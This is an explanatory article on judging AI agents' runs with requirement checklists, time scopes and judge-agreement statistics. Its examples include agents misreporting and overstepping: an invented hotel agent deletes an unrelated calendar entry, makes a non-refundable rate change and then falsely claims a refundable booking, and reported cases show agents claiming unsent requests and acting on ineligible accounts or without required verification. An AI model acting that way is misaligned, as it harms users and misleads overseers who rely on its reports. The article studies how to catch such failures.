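# Judging AI agents' runs by task requirements and milestones

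## Agent logs and two ways to divide the judging

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, calling tools, clicking, running code or writing to people, and it looks at what comes back before it acts again. One attempt at a task is a *run*. The software around the agent keeps a *log* of the run's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and screenshots, in order. Papers also call this a trajectory or transcript. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) represents each step of such a log as the agent's thought, the tool it picks, the input it gives the tool, and the observation the tool returns. The last step holds the final answer.

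Somebody then has to decide whether the run did what the user wanted, and the agent's closing message is a poor guide. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), a benchmark of everyday errands such as food deliveries and hotel bookings, includes a log in which a user wants a restaurant table near the accessible pathway. The agent makes the reservation and reports that it has noted the request. But the booking call contains only the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and the user's ID, so as far as the log shows, the restaurant never received the request.

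A *verifier*, a program that tests the final state or files, can do some of the checking. For instance, it can test whether a database holds the right order. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentHorizon* that such scripts become hard to write once a task has several valid outcomes. Comparing the log with a single reference run is no better because, as Kim and colleagues observe, users' requests often allow more than one good route. So evaluators turn to a *judge*, a language model that assesses the run from its log. In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the whole log and gives a single pass-or-fail answer, called a *whole-log verdict*.

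### A hotel booking in 120 steps

The example that runs through everything below is invented. A user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for the nights of 12 and 13 March, at most €150 a night and within 1 km of the station, to email the confirmation to Ana, and never to charge the company card. The run takes 120 steps of about 1,500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which makes 180,000 tokens. Most of the steps are dull. These are the ones that matter:

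| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 | The agent runs a filtered hotel search |
| 31 | It reads a room's details: €140, refundable, 0.6 km from the station |
| 52 | It chooses the user's personal card |
| 58 | It books the room |
| 71 | It emails the confirmation to Ana |
| 84 | It deletes an unrelated calendar entry |
| 97 | It changes the booking to a €120 rate |
| 98 | The tool output marks the new rate as non-refundable and gives a new confirmation number |
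| 120 | The final message claims a refundable booking |

If the agent had stopped after step 71, the run would have succeeded. By step 98, the room is no longer refundable, Ana has an outdated confirmation, and the agent has deleted a calendar entry that nobody asked it to touch. The price, distance and card are all correct, and nothing in the final message suggests a problem.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

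A *false pass* is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful run that it rejects. The same terms apply when the judge wrongly counts a single condition of the task as met or unmet. False fails make agents look worse than they are and discard good training examples, while false passes make agents look better than they are and add bad examples to the training data.

Lù and colleagues provide real counts. Their annotators recorded themselves doing pairs of computer tasks whose instructions differ in one detail that matters. Matching a recording with its own instruction gives a success; swapping the two instructions gives a failure that looks perfectly competent. In one trial the researchers withheld the screenshots, so that the judge had only the instruction and the list of actions:

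| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run | 205 | 46 (false fails) |
| Failed run | 181 (false passes) | 92 |

The judge was right on 297 of 524 runs, or 57%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this figure for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if two raters assigned passes at random, each at its own pass rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Here the judge accepted 73.7% of the runs, and 47.9% had succeeded. By chance, the verdict and the true outcome would both be "pass" in 35.3% of cases (0.737 × 0.479) and both "fail" in 13.7%, so pₑ is 0.49 and κ is about 0.15.

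In another trial, the researchers withheld the instruction but kept the screenshots and actions. The judge accepted 519 of the 524 runs, including all 273 failures, which puts kappa slightly below zero. Raw accuracy can hide this problem. If 90% of the runs had succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would be 90% accurate but still have a kappa of 0.

Agreement between humans gives a sense of what a good kappa value is. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently choose between the two agent logs in each pair. Their kappa ranged from 0.71 on complex planning tasks to 0.86 on refusals of unsafe requests, which statisticians conventionally describe as substantial to almost perfect agreement.

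Kappa, like most single figures, still merges the two kinds of mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers judges of transaction agents in live use, separates the question of whether a judge ranks like a human from the question of what it misses. On the harder part of *AgentHorizon*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B, each in its better set-up, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones), at 77.7% and 77.6%. But Gemini misjudged 34.4% of the successful runs and 10.3% of the failed ones, while Qwen misjudged 6.2% and 38.5%. This difference matters when deciding whether to trust an agent with a credit card, because Qwen passed far more of the failed runs.

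A high catch rate also doesn't prove much by itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the judge could see no sign of them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, but only because it flagged clean runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. That result is impressive, but the desk was scripted and each faulty run had only one planted fault, which probably made the runs easier to judge than a live agent's log.

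### What length does to a judge

A long log may exceed a model's context limit, the most text the model can take in one request. The hotel log's 180,000 tokens would exceed DeepSeek-V3.2's limit of 128,000 and only just fit within Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000. Other models take more, but logs can also be longer. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, compared five collections of failed runs and found median sizes from 2,400 to 286,000 tokens. Screenshots make logs even harder to fit. To get runs of up to about 300 steps into one request, Lù and colleagues shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, pasted four frames into one image, which may make small print unreadable.

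Judges can do badly on a long log even when it fits in the context window. Wang and colleagues asked judges to pick the better of two logs. Accuracy held steady below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop calls for some caution because the judges had to read both logs at once and the longest single log has under 30,000 tokens, so few cases were that long. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar decline with single runs. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The errors they missed included small ones in long messages.

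A model may overlook information in its input partly because of where that information appears. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) recounts that Liu and colleagues showed models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from either end. Cutting out the middle isn't a safe fix, because facts that were hard to use there would be lost entirely. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested the effect on newer models by placing a school maths problem within filler text. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for two of the four models tested and left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

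The effect isn't universal. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no drop in performance for material in the middle of the context, up to 97.5% of Claude's context limit, when each question named a unique combination of drug, target and assay. That suggests a difference, relevant to judging, between questions that resemble such lookups, like "What confirmation number did the tool return after the rate change?", and broader ones, like "Did anything go wrong in this run?"

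Judges also have trouble with conditions that the user states early and the agent breaks late. Wang and colleagues describe judges that excuse a final safety violation because so many good turns came before it, and judges that reward an agent for completing the original plan after the user has changed the request. In the hotel run, a judge reads "refundable" in the task, sees a refundable room at step 31 and a booking at step 58, and may well treat the condition as met forty steps before the agent breaks it.

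Judges do seem to stop investigating early. Raj and colleagues had models look for the root cause of failed runs and then prompted them to continue. Merely asking Claude Opus 4.8 to reconsider raised its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.471 to 0.479, while telling it to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised the score to 0.608. With GPT-5.5, both prompts gave the same improvement, so unread evidence can't be the full explanation.

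### By position or by requirement, all or part

One way to give the judge less to do at once is to cut the log into *windows*, stretches of consecutive steps chosen by position alone. The hotel log makes six windows of 20 steps. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) warns that chunks of fixed length separate actions from the observations that belong to them. They look for safe places to cut, and they pass a compressed memory from each chunk to the next.

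The other way starts from the task. A *requirement* is one checkable condition that the task places on the run or its result, such as "the room costs at most €150 a night". The full set of requirements is the *checklist*. (Papers also call requirements criteria or rubric items, and the checklist a rubric.) Some requirements are *prohibitions*, things that must never happen during the run, such as a charge to the company card. A *milestone* is an intermediate state that every acceptable run must reach, sometimes only after reaching others. For example, a booking must exist before the agent can email its confirmation. The judge gives a verdict on each item, or *abstains* if the log holds too little evidence to decide.

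It is tempting to treat these as two rival packages, small pieces of log against a list of questions. But how to divide the verdicts and how much of the log to show the judge are separate decisions, and all four combinations make sense:

| | Judge sees the whole log | Judge sees part of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts by position | A verdict on each step or window, with the rest of the run in view | A verdict on each window from that window alone |
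| Verdicts by requirement | The checklist, answered from the entire log | Each requirement, answered from selected steps or from one window at a time |

A whole-log verdict has no place in the table, since it divides nothing. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, belongs mostly in the top left cell: its judge receives an entire run in one request and then labels every step, noting which subgoals the step serves and whether it advances or completes them. *VitaBench* belongs in the bottom right. Its judge reads ten turns at a time, two of them shared with the neighbouring window, and each time it also gets the user's full instruction and the current state of the checklist. The windows there only organise the reading, and the verdicts belong to the requirements. (When the team removed one ingredient at a time, the checklist proved to matter far more than the windows.)

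Showing the judge less of the log does not always help, either. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 judged better when it could use tools to open selected steps than when it received the whole log, but Qwen 3.6 27B judged worse.

### What each judge could catch in the hotel run

If the window judge has the task text, it can compare the change to a non-refundable rate in its fifth window (steps 81 to 100) with the word "refundable" in the task. It can also see that the agent deletes a calendar entry, although the task has nothing to do with calendars. Without the task text, the rate change looks like a saving of €20 a night for the user.

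This judge can't detect the outdated email because the mistake shows only when steps 71 and 98 are read together, and they fall in different windows. At step 71, in the fourth window, the agent sends Ana a correct confirmation. At step 98, in the fifth, a new confirmation number appears, but the agent sends no email. The windows overlap by two steps, which is too few to put both steps, 27 apart, in one window.

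Notes passed from one window to the next might help, depending on the rules for them. According to the main text of *VitaBench*, a requirement stays marked as satisfied permanently once the agent meets it in any window. Under that rule, "refundable" would be marked when the agent booked the room and stay marked after step 98, producing a false pass. The prompt in the appendix is more sensible because it lets the judge change a "true" back to "false" if, in the current window, the agent has overturned an earlier correct result. A judge with that permission and a note that the email had been sent would have a fair chance of catching both problems.

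The checklist judge has one item for refundability and one for the email, and for each it can combine steps from anywhere in the log, including 71 and 98. No item concerns the calendar, so the checklist doesn't cover the deletion at step 84 (a separate section discusses such failures). A judge that reads the log without a checklist can see the deletion but may not object to it. In *AgentHorizon*, judges identified unrequested side effects less often than any other kind of mistake. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right kind of mistake in 24.1% of these cases, compared with 77.7% for failures of the main goal. The figure for side effects is low partly because rejecting a run for a different reason also counted as a miss.

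Even the email item works only if it is worded well. A judge that reads "email the confirmation to Ana" literally will find step 71 and mark the item as met. The item must require that Ana received the confirmation of the booking that is in place at the end of the run.

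## Writing requirements that a judge can check

To make a checklist, the writer marks every requirement in the user's request and rewrites each one as a condition that a run either meets or doesn't. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of computer-operating agents, aims for "specific, individually checkable questions". These are written before a run is scored, and the original task settles any doubt about their meaning.

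The quality of this list strongly affects how well a judge agrees with humans. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raised a web-task judge's agreement with humans from almost none to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. They attribute about half of the gain to better checklists, though they call that estimate anecdotal.

### From the request to a list

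The first step is to split compound requirements into single conditions. "A refundable room for 12 and 13 March, at most €150 a night and within 1 km of the station" contains four conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judges often focus on the part of a compound question that stands out most. The paper scored coding runs on three narrower questions: whether the run satisfied the task's requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of error signals. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. The gain is small, and some of it may come from averaging several scores, whatever they measure.

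Next, the writer removes any requirement to use a particular method, unless the user prescribed it. The judge's prompt in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) calls for all the necessary conditions in the task but not for specific operations. An item such as "the agent applies the refundable filter" would fail an agent that read each room's terms instead. One task in *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants on a simulated desktop, does prescribe a step. The agent must check a chat app to make sure Pam is among the user's contacts before sending her $100. That check should have its own item, even if the transfer would have gone through without it.

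Each item then needs a note on what would count as proof. For refundability, that could be the rate terms the booking tool returned, but not the agent's claim about them. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, requires each item to be written so that a judge can decide it from the log alone, without a web search or specialist knowledge. "Within 1 km of the station" meets this requirement only if the log contains a distance or a map.

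The writer can now delete duplicates. If one item says "at most €150 a night" and another says "at most €300 in total", an agent could lose marks twice for booking one expensive room. The writer should also delete items that the user never asked for, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. They found that language models often add these when drafting checklists. For example, an agent that found a suitable room straight away would lose marks under "The agent compares at least three hotels".

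Some requirements still overlap because one can't be met without another, as with Ana's confirmation and the booking. The writer records these links so that whoever computes the score can avoid counting one error several times.

Requests with a fallback need a different label. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who wants organic blueberries or, if the shop has none, ordinary ones. They label the two requirements as conditional and score only the one that applies. If both counted, even a perfect run would fail one of them.

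### DevAI's linked requirements

An early model of this approach is DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks that Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, an average of between six and seven each. The team wanted every requirement to be explicit, binary and easy to evaluate, and moved anything subjective into a separate list of 125 optional preferences.

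Separating requirements from preferences can let weak work pass. In one task, the user wants a program that recognises emotions in speech, with "robust" audio preprocessing, but the requirement is only that a named file contains code for noise removal and normalisation. Whether the code removes noise effectively is a preference, so an agent can meet the requirement with a weak noise filter.

Each requirement has a number, a criterion, a category, an empty field for the verdict and a list of prerequisites. The prerequisites form a directed acyclic graph, which means that the links run one way and never loop back. In the speech task, extracting features from the audio depends on loading the dataset and preprocessing it. Human evaluators scored three coding agents with and without these links:

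| Agent | Requirements met, ignoring prerequisites | Requirements met, taking prerequisites into account |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% |

Much of this drop is reasonable, since a chart of results is worth little if the agent never loaded the real data. But some of the prerequisites are doubtful. In the speech task, the confusion matrix (a table of which emotions the program mixes up) has the saved accuracy file as a prerequisite. An agent that draws a correct matrix but doesn't save that file fails both requirements. It would be better to list a prerequisite only where the later result is impossible or worthless without it.

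Even DevAI's explicit requirements left room for interpretation. Pairs of evaluators disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of them before discussing their verdicts. Some of this was error, but the evaluators had also followed different rules. One rejected code that replaced the real dataset with simple synthetic data. When a requirement failed only because an earlier one had, another judged it as if a minimal version of the earlier work existed. The third ran no code and was lenient with vague requirements. DevAI's requirements specify what the agent should build but give the evaluator little guidance on how to check it.

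### Adding a note on proof

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 long web tasks with 1,225 items, between 3 and 12 per task and 6.1 on average. Each item has a *requirement*, which is a single checkpoint, and a *verification*, which describes how a grader should check whether the agent reached it. The judge receives one item at a time, along with the full list of actions and every screenshot, and answers "success" or "failure".

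For the hardest tasks, the team also set rules for writing the items. Every item must trace back to something the user explicitly asked for, and quantities must match the request exactly. If the user wants exactly ten surgeons in a spreadsheet, the item must require exactly ten. Writers may not require deliverables, websites, fields or numbers of open tabs that the user didn't ask for.

Besides adjusting the items, the team rewrote the tasks so that users ask for visible evidence, such as pages left open in tabs or products placed in a cart. This makes grading easier, but it also adds steps that the people whose browsing inspired the tasks may never have wanted.

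A proof note can also be too narrow about what counts as evidence. *MyPCBench* reuses the *Odysseys* format, and its reviewers confirmed that a judge could check each item from a screenshot of a step. Yet some agents do much of their work on the command line, which leaves few screenshots. When *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also let the judge read terminal output and tool responses, GPT-5.5's score on *MyPCBench* rose from an officially reported 45.1% to 85.0%. The new figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so the extra evidence explains only part of the rise. Still, a good note states the fact to be established and allows any reliable evidence of it.

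### When a requirement must hold

A condition can be true at step 58 and false at step 98, so each item also needs a *time scope*. Let *C* be the condition and *T* the last step of the run. There are three scopes:

- **True at the end:** *C* holds after step *T*. The room must still be refundable when the agent stops.
- **True at some point:** *C* holds after at least one step. If the user asks the agent to play a video, it doesn't matter that the video has stopped by the end.
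- **Never true:** *C* holds after no step. This is the scope of a prohibition, such as the one on charging the company card.

The wrong scope produces a wrong verdict even if the judge reads the log perfectly:

| The task demands | The item checks | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| True at the end | True at some point | False pass: the agent books a refundable room, then changes the rate |
| True at the end | Never false after booking | False fail: the agent books the wrong dates, then corrects them |
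| True at some point | True at the end | False fail: the agent plays the video, then closes it |
| Never true | Not true at the end | False pass: the agent charges the company card, then gets a refund |

The first and third errors occur because anything true at the end was also true at some point, which makes "at some point" the easier condition to meet. Using it by mistake can therefore only produce false passes, and using "at the end" by mistake can only produce false fails.

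The scope also determines whether a mistake still counts after the agent fixes it. An item with the scope "at the end" can pass if the agent fixes the mistake before the run ends. Hu and colleagues also disregard repaired mistakes when they analyze failed runs, since they look for the earliest harmful action that the agent doesn't undo. A prohibition remains violated after a repair, so it should cover only things that the user would object to even if the agent reversed them.

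Published formats often leave the scope implicit. Under the rule in the main text of *VitaBench*, an item stays satisfied once the agent has met it, so every item has the scope "at some point". In *Odysseys*, human annotators rated whether the agent satisfied each item during the run, and the judge's prompt contains no rule about timing. Leaving the scope implicit works for "report the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse" but not for "keep the three tabs open", where the item's wording has to make the scope clear.

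A run can end with the correct result and still be wrong because the agent also did something it shouldn't have. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, restarted several models from the same saved points in simulated bank conversations. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the cash-machine limit on an account that qualified, then raised it on another that didn't. An item that required the higher limit on the first account would pass under any sensible scope. To catch the second action, the checklist needs an item that prohibits raising the limit on an ineligible account.

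### A contract fixed before judging

Guo and colleagues set out requirements in what they call a *task contract*. They used it to assess 1,451 runs of the banking tasks in τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. In a first pass, a language model writes the contract, which lists the user's goal, the relevant entities (such as accounts), the constraints, the required actions and the valid final states. The model is told not to score the agent during this pass.

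The contract is then frozen. In a second pass, a model receives the run and the contract and marks each item as satisfied, partial, failed, omitted or not exposed. The last status seems to be for items that the run gave no chance to test. The model also lists the turns that support its verdict and the turns where something is missing. It doesn't see which agent produced the run or how the benchmark scored it. Its output includes a hash of the contract, a short code computed from the text that would reveal any later edit. Ordinary software then converts the statuses into scores of 0, 0.5 or 1.

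Freezing the list guards against a problem that Rosset and colleagues found. When a model wrote the checklist and scored the run in a single request, it tailored the items to what the agent had done. A model that had already read the hotel log might include "the agent secures a lower price" and give credit for the change that made the room non-refundable.

A bank's policies prescribe certain steps, so the contract can list "required actions" without breaking the rule about leaving out the route. In another of the saved situations, Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked a stolen card without the required verification in all three repetitions, and did so again when a prompt reminded it to check the applicable requirements. A judge using a checklist limited to the result would have missed the breach, because the customer may well have wanted the card blocked.

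Guo and colleagues did not test whether their contract makes verdicts more accurate. Their software accepted 1,439 of the assessments automatically, and an AI assistant settled the other 12, with no independent check by two human annotators. The evidence for freezing therefore comes mainly from the experience of Rosset and colleagues.

### How much one item should cover

The same run, with the same two mistakes, can receive very different scores depending on how finely the writer divides the task. If dates, refundability, price, distance, Ana's email and the company card are one item each, the hotel run meets four out of six, or 67%. If the writer merges the first four into "the agent books a suitable room", the run meets one out of three, or 33%. If the writer instead adds ten trivial items, such as "the agent opens the search page", to the original six, the run meets 14 out of 16, or 88%.

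If every item must pass, the run fails in all three versions, provided the judge notices the problem. The judge is less likely to notice it with the coarse item, because the dates, price and distance are all correct and the room could easily seem suitable. *DRACO* similarly warns that, in training, an item generalised too far becomes a broad measure of quality that the agent already satisfies, so it no longer provides a useful signal.

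Coarse items also hide how far an agent got. One *Odysseys* item requires an itinerary with all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, each with an official game date and matchup. Under a strict reading, an itinerary with 29 stadiums gets the same verdict as a blank page. Thirty separate items would show the difference, but they would outweigh the items about travel and accommodation. The writer could give the thirty items weights that add up to the weight of one ordinary item, or keep a single item and allow a "partial" verdict, as Guo and colleagues do.

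Overly fine items do more harm when they prescribe how the agent must do the task. Trivial items that every agent meets inflate the average but don't change a strict verdict, but an item like "the agent sorts the results by price" can fail a run that did everything the user wanted. So a requirement is worth splitting if one part can be met without the other and the user would care about the difference. For example, price and refundability should be separate items, but opening the search page doesn't need its own.

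### The hotel checklist

The hotel request becomes six requirements. In the table, "final booking" means the booking in place when the run ends.

| | Requirement | Scope | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The final booking covers the nights of 12 and 13 March | True at the end | Arrival on 12 March and departure on 14 March in the latest booking record |
| R2 | The final booking is refundable | True at the end | The rate terms returned with the latest booking or change; the agent's own statement is not enough |
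| R3 | The final booking costs at most €150 a night | True at the end | The nightly price in the latest booking record |
| R4 | The hotel in the final booking is within 1 km of the station in Lyon | True at the end | A distance or map in the log for that hotel |
| R5 | Ana has received the confirmation of the final booking by email | True at the end | A successful email to Ana's address with the current confirmation number |
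| R6 | The company card is never charged | Never true: a charge to the card | The payment method for every charge in the run; selecting the card without paying is not a breach |

A carelessly written proof note can add a requirement that the user never set. In R4, for example, the user didn't say which of Lyon's main railway stations they meant, so the note should accept any of them unless the rest of the conversation makes clear which one.

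R1 to R5 all depend on a booking being in place at the end, but R5 doesn't depend on R2. Ana could hold the correct confirmation for a non-refundable room, and making R5 depend on R2 would count the rate change twice. R6 depends on nothing, and an agent that does no work meets it, so a pass on R6 is little evidence of progress.

"The agent books a refundable room" would be a bad wording of R2, because it remains true after the rate change and so produces a false pass. It describes an event, but the user cares about the booking they end up with.

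R5 has the same weakness if it only repeats the user's words, "email the confirmation to Ana". A writer who notices this might overcorrect with "The agent uses the email tool to send Ana a new message after its last change to the booking". That would catch the outdated confirmation in the hotel run, but it would produce a false fail if the agent had entered Ana's address in the booking form and the hotel site had automatically emailed her each new confirmation. Ana would then have the right document without any message from the agent.

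## Who writes the requirements

A careful person can write the six-item hotel checklist in one sitting. But a benchmark may need more than a hundred such lists, and a training set may need thousands, so many teams leave part of the writing to a language model. There are four common ways to split the work:

| Who writes | What people do | Human work for each extra task |
|---|---|---|
| People | Write and check every item | A whole checklist |
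| A model, then people | Correct the model's drafts | A correction |
| A model that follows people's rules | Write the rules once and review doubtful items | Little |
| A model alone | Write a prompt | None |

The evidence for choosing among the four approaches is patchy. Nobody seems to have tried them all on the same agent runs, and some of the best measurements come from chatbot responses or saved files instead of logs.

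### People write every list

The *VitaBench* team wrote its checklists by hand. How much work this takes depends largely on how many people check each list. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an unusually careful procedure for 1,147 pairs of chatbot responses. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no items from the user's request, without seeing either response. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, kept only the items the annotators agreed on, and removed contradictions and overlaps. The team then tested some of the lists on responses it had set aside. Each list of two to ten items therefore took the time of at least three people.

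People can supply requirements that the request only implies. If a user asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, the annotators' list includes rest breaks and accessible routes. These requirements resemble the phantom criteria that Rosset and colleagues warn about, but a tour without rest breaks would fail the people it is for, whereas the user in the hotel example loses nothing if the agent doesn't compare three hotels.

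Having two writers helps separate real requirements from personal preferences, because an item that only one of them lists may be a preference. But it may also be a real requirement that the other writer missed, so keeping only the items both writers list can make the list worse.

### A model drafts and people correct

The *Odysseys* checklists fall into this group, but *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the work involved in correcting drafts. The benchmark has 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as replacing a word throughout a presentation. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted the checklists, including the code or model prompt that checks each item. Six people corrected the drafts, then swapped them and corrected them again.

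More than 81% of the drafts needed fixing. The work took about 150 hours, or an hour and a quarter per task, even though the team expected a person to finish 90 of the 120 tasks in about five minutes or less.

Some draft requirements left out the main point of the task. One user wanted a slide in the "Three Content" layout, with the material rearranged into three columns and a new column explaining a medical distinction. The draft checked only whether the agent had selected the layout, so an agent could have passed without moving any text. Other drafts were too brittle or too coarse. One used a numerical test to decide whether a background was light blue, and the reviewers changed it to ask a model that could see the slide. Another gave no credit for replacing "Liability" with "Debt" until every instance had been replaced.

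The reviewers also found faults in the tasks themselves and reworded more than 31% of them. One task asked for a new lecture number in the slide footers, which the online version of PowerPoint can't change. A model working alone might well have written an item for the footers that no run could meet.

Writing a checklist for a log judge probably takes less than those 150 hours, because much of the work in *PPT-EVAL* went into scoring code, and an item for a log judge can be a sentence or two of plain English.

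The annotators tested the corrected lists by making several attempts at each of 30 tasks, aiming for different degrees of completion. They compared the score each attempt should have received with the score it got. The two sets of scores ranked the attempts in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77 (1 means identical order). Every attempt without progress and 89% of the perfect ones scored in the right category, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress did.

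These results are encouraging, but the people who made the attempts seem to be the ones who had corrected the lists, so they already shared an idea of what each task required. Gandhi and colleagues also don't report how the uncorrected drafts would have scored, so it is hard to say how much the 150 hours improved accuracy.

### People write the rules and a model applies them

Correcting every draft becomes expensive with thousands of tasks. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, try to keep people in charge without asking them to edit each list. They developed their method, GCPC for short, on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tool-using tasks that already have official verifiers. It works as follows:

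1. **People write the rules once.** Every item must make sense on its own, must not repeat another item, and must apply to all valid ways of doing the task. The rules also say where items may come from and which automatic checks they must pass.
2. **A model reads the task.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the rules, the task instruction and the official verifier. It doesn't see any runs, their results or the reference solution. Without the reference solution, the model is less likely to turn one good method into a requirement.
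3. **The model writes the items.** It must attach to each one an exact quotation from the instruction.
4. **The model assigns a verification route.** *Assertion* means that the official verifier already contains a test for the item. *Generated* means that a program could test it but nobody has written the program yet. *Judge* means that the item can't be decided without judgment.
5. **A program checks the items.** It confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the instruction, that any test the item refers to exists, and that the item states a requirement of the task instead of merely copying test code. If a list fails, the team reviews the failure and generates the list again.
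6. **The team freezes the list** before a judge reads any run.

The result was 713 items, with between 4 and 15 per task:

| Route | Share of items | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 82.3% | 587 |
| Generated | 14.9% | 106 |
| Judge | 2.8% | 20 |

The routes describe how someone could check an item, but in GCPC's scoring step a judge model first labels every item from the log, whatever its route. Suppose the hotel task came with a verifier that tests the dates, price and cancellation terms of the final booking. R1 to R3 would then take the assertion route. R4 to R6 would be "generated", because a program could calculate the distance to the station, search Ana's inbox for the current confirmation number and read the payment records. If the user had also asked for a friendly email, that item would need a judge.

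GCPC's low cost depends on existing tests. More than four-fifths of its items are based on tests that the benchmark's creators wrote, and a team without such tests would find GCPC much harder to use.

Requiring a quotation from the request for each item is a simple way to discourage phantom criteria, such as "The agent compares at least three hotels", which no phrase in the hotel request supports. But the program checks only that the quoted words appear in the request, so the model could attach "book a refundable hotel room" to that item and it would pass. Similarly, "email the confirmation to Ana" would pass with a bad wording of R5 as well as a good one. A person still has to check each item, but the quotation lets them do it quickly.

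Qin and colleagues sort requirements into five categories: understanding the task, obtaining material, computing, constructing the output and validating it. They also tested their rules on 20 SkillsBench tasks that they hadn't used to develop the rules. The categories covered 355 of the 357 requirements stated in the instructions, and all 214 checklist items passed the automatic checks. The first figure seems to mean only that almost every stated requirement fits one of the categories, so the checklist could still lack items for some of them.

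The lists also get shorter when the instruction gives less detail. GCPC produced about eight items per task on SkillsBench but only about three on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported software bugs. On one of those bugs, a successful run and a failed run both met all three items, and only the official tests distinguished them. The need for a quotation may contribute to this, since the bug report contains nothing to quote for a behavior that appears only in the tests.

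Lists written this way seem better than those a model writes from the request alone. Qin and colleagues compared GCPC with TICK, an earlier method of that kind, using the same judge model. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance level). GCPC reached 0.689, while TICK reached 0.598, or 0.610 after they adapted its prompt to agent runs. Using the same five questions for every task did about as well as TICK, at 0.613.

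The methods didn't score exactly the same set of runs, and GCPC had another advantage. The model that wrote its lists had seen the official verifier, whose result defines success in this comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the human rules. GCPC's lead was smaller when people instead chose the better of two runs of the same task. It agreed with them 73.0% of the time, and TICK agreed 69.1% of the time.

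### A model writes alone

*RubricBench* isolates the effect of the list more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge two responses to the same request and asked which was better. They kept the judge and its prompt the same and changed only the source of the checklist:

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
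| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing the judge's own list of requirements with a human-written one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points for all seven models in the experiment. The models could apply a good list reasonably well but couldn't write one.

More computation didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled lists to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human-written items, compared with 58.0% with the full list it wrote itself.

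Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating lists using models. The generated lists included only 26% to 54% of the items that people had written, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these unmatched items hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because an item can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it.

A separate analysis rated how necessary each item was. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the human-written ones, a much smaller gap than talk of hallucinations suggests. Models were also more likely to write items that were both strict and unnecessary (13.7% against 8.4%), which do the most damage because they can fail a good answer.

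For example, a user wanted Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written list required the response to admit this and say which cases it would handle. The model's list required the code to handle every case and to use a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. Using the model's list, the judge rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything.

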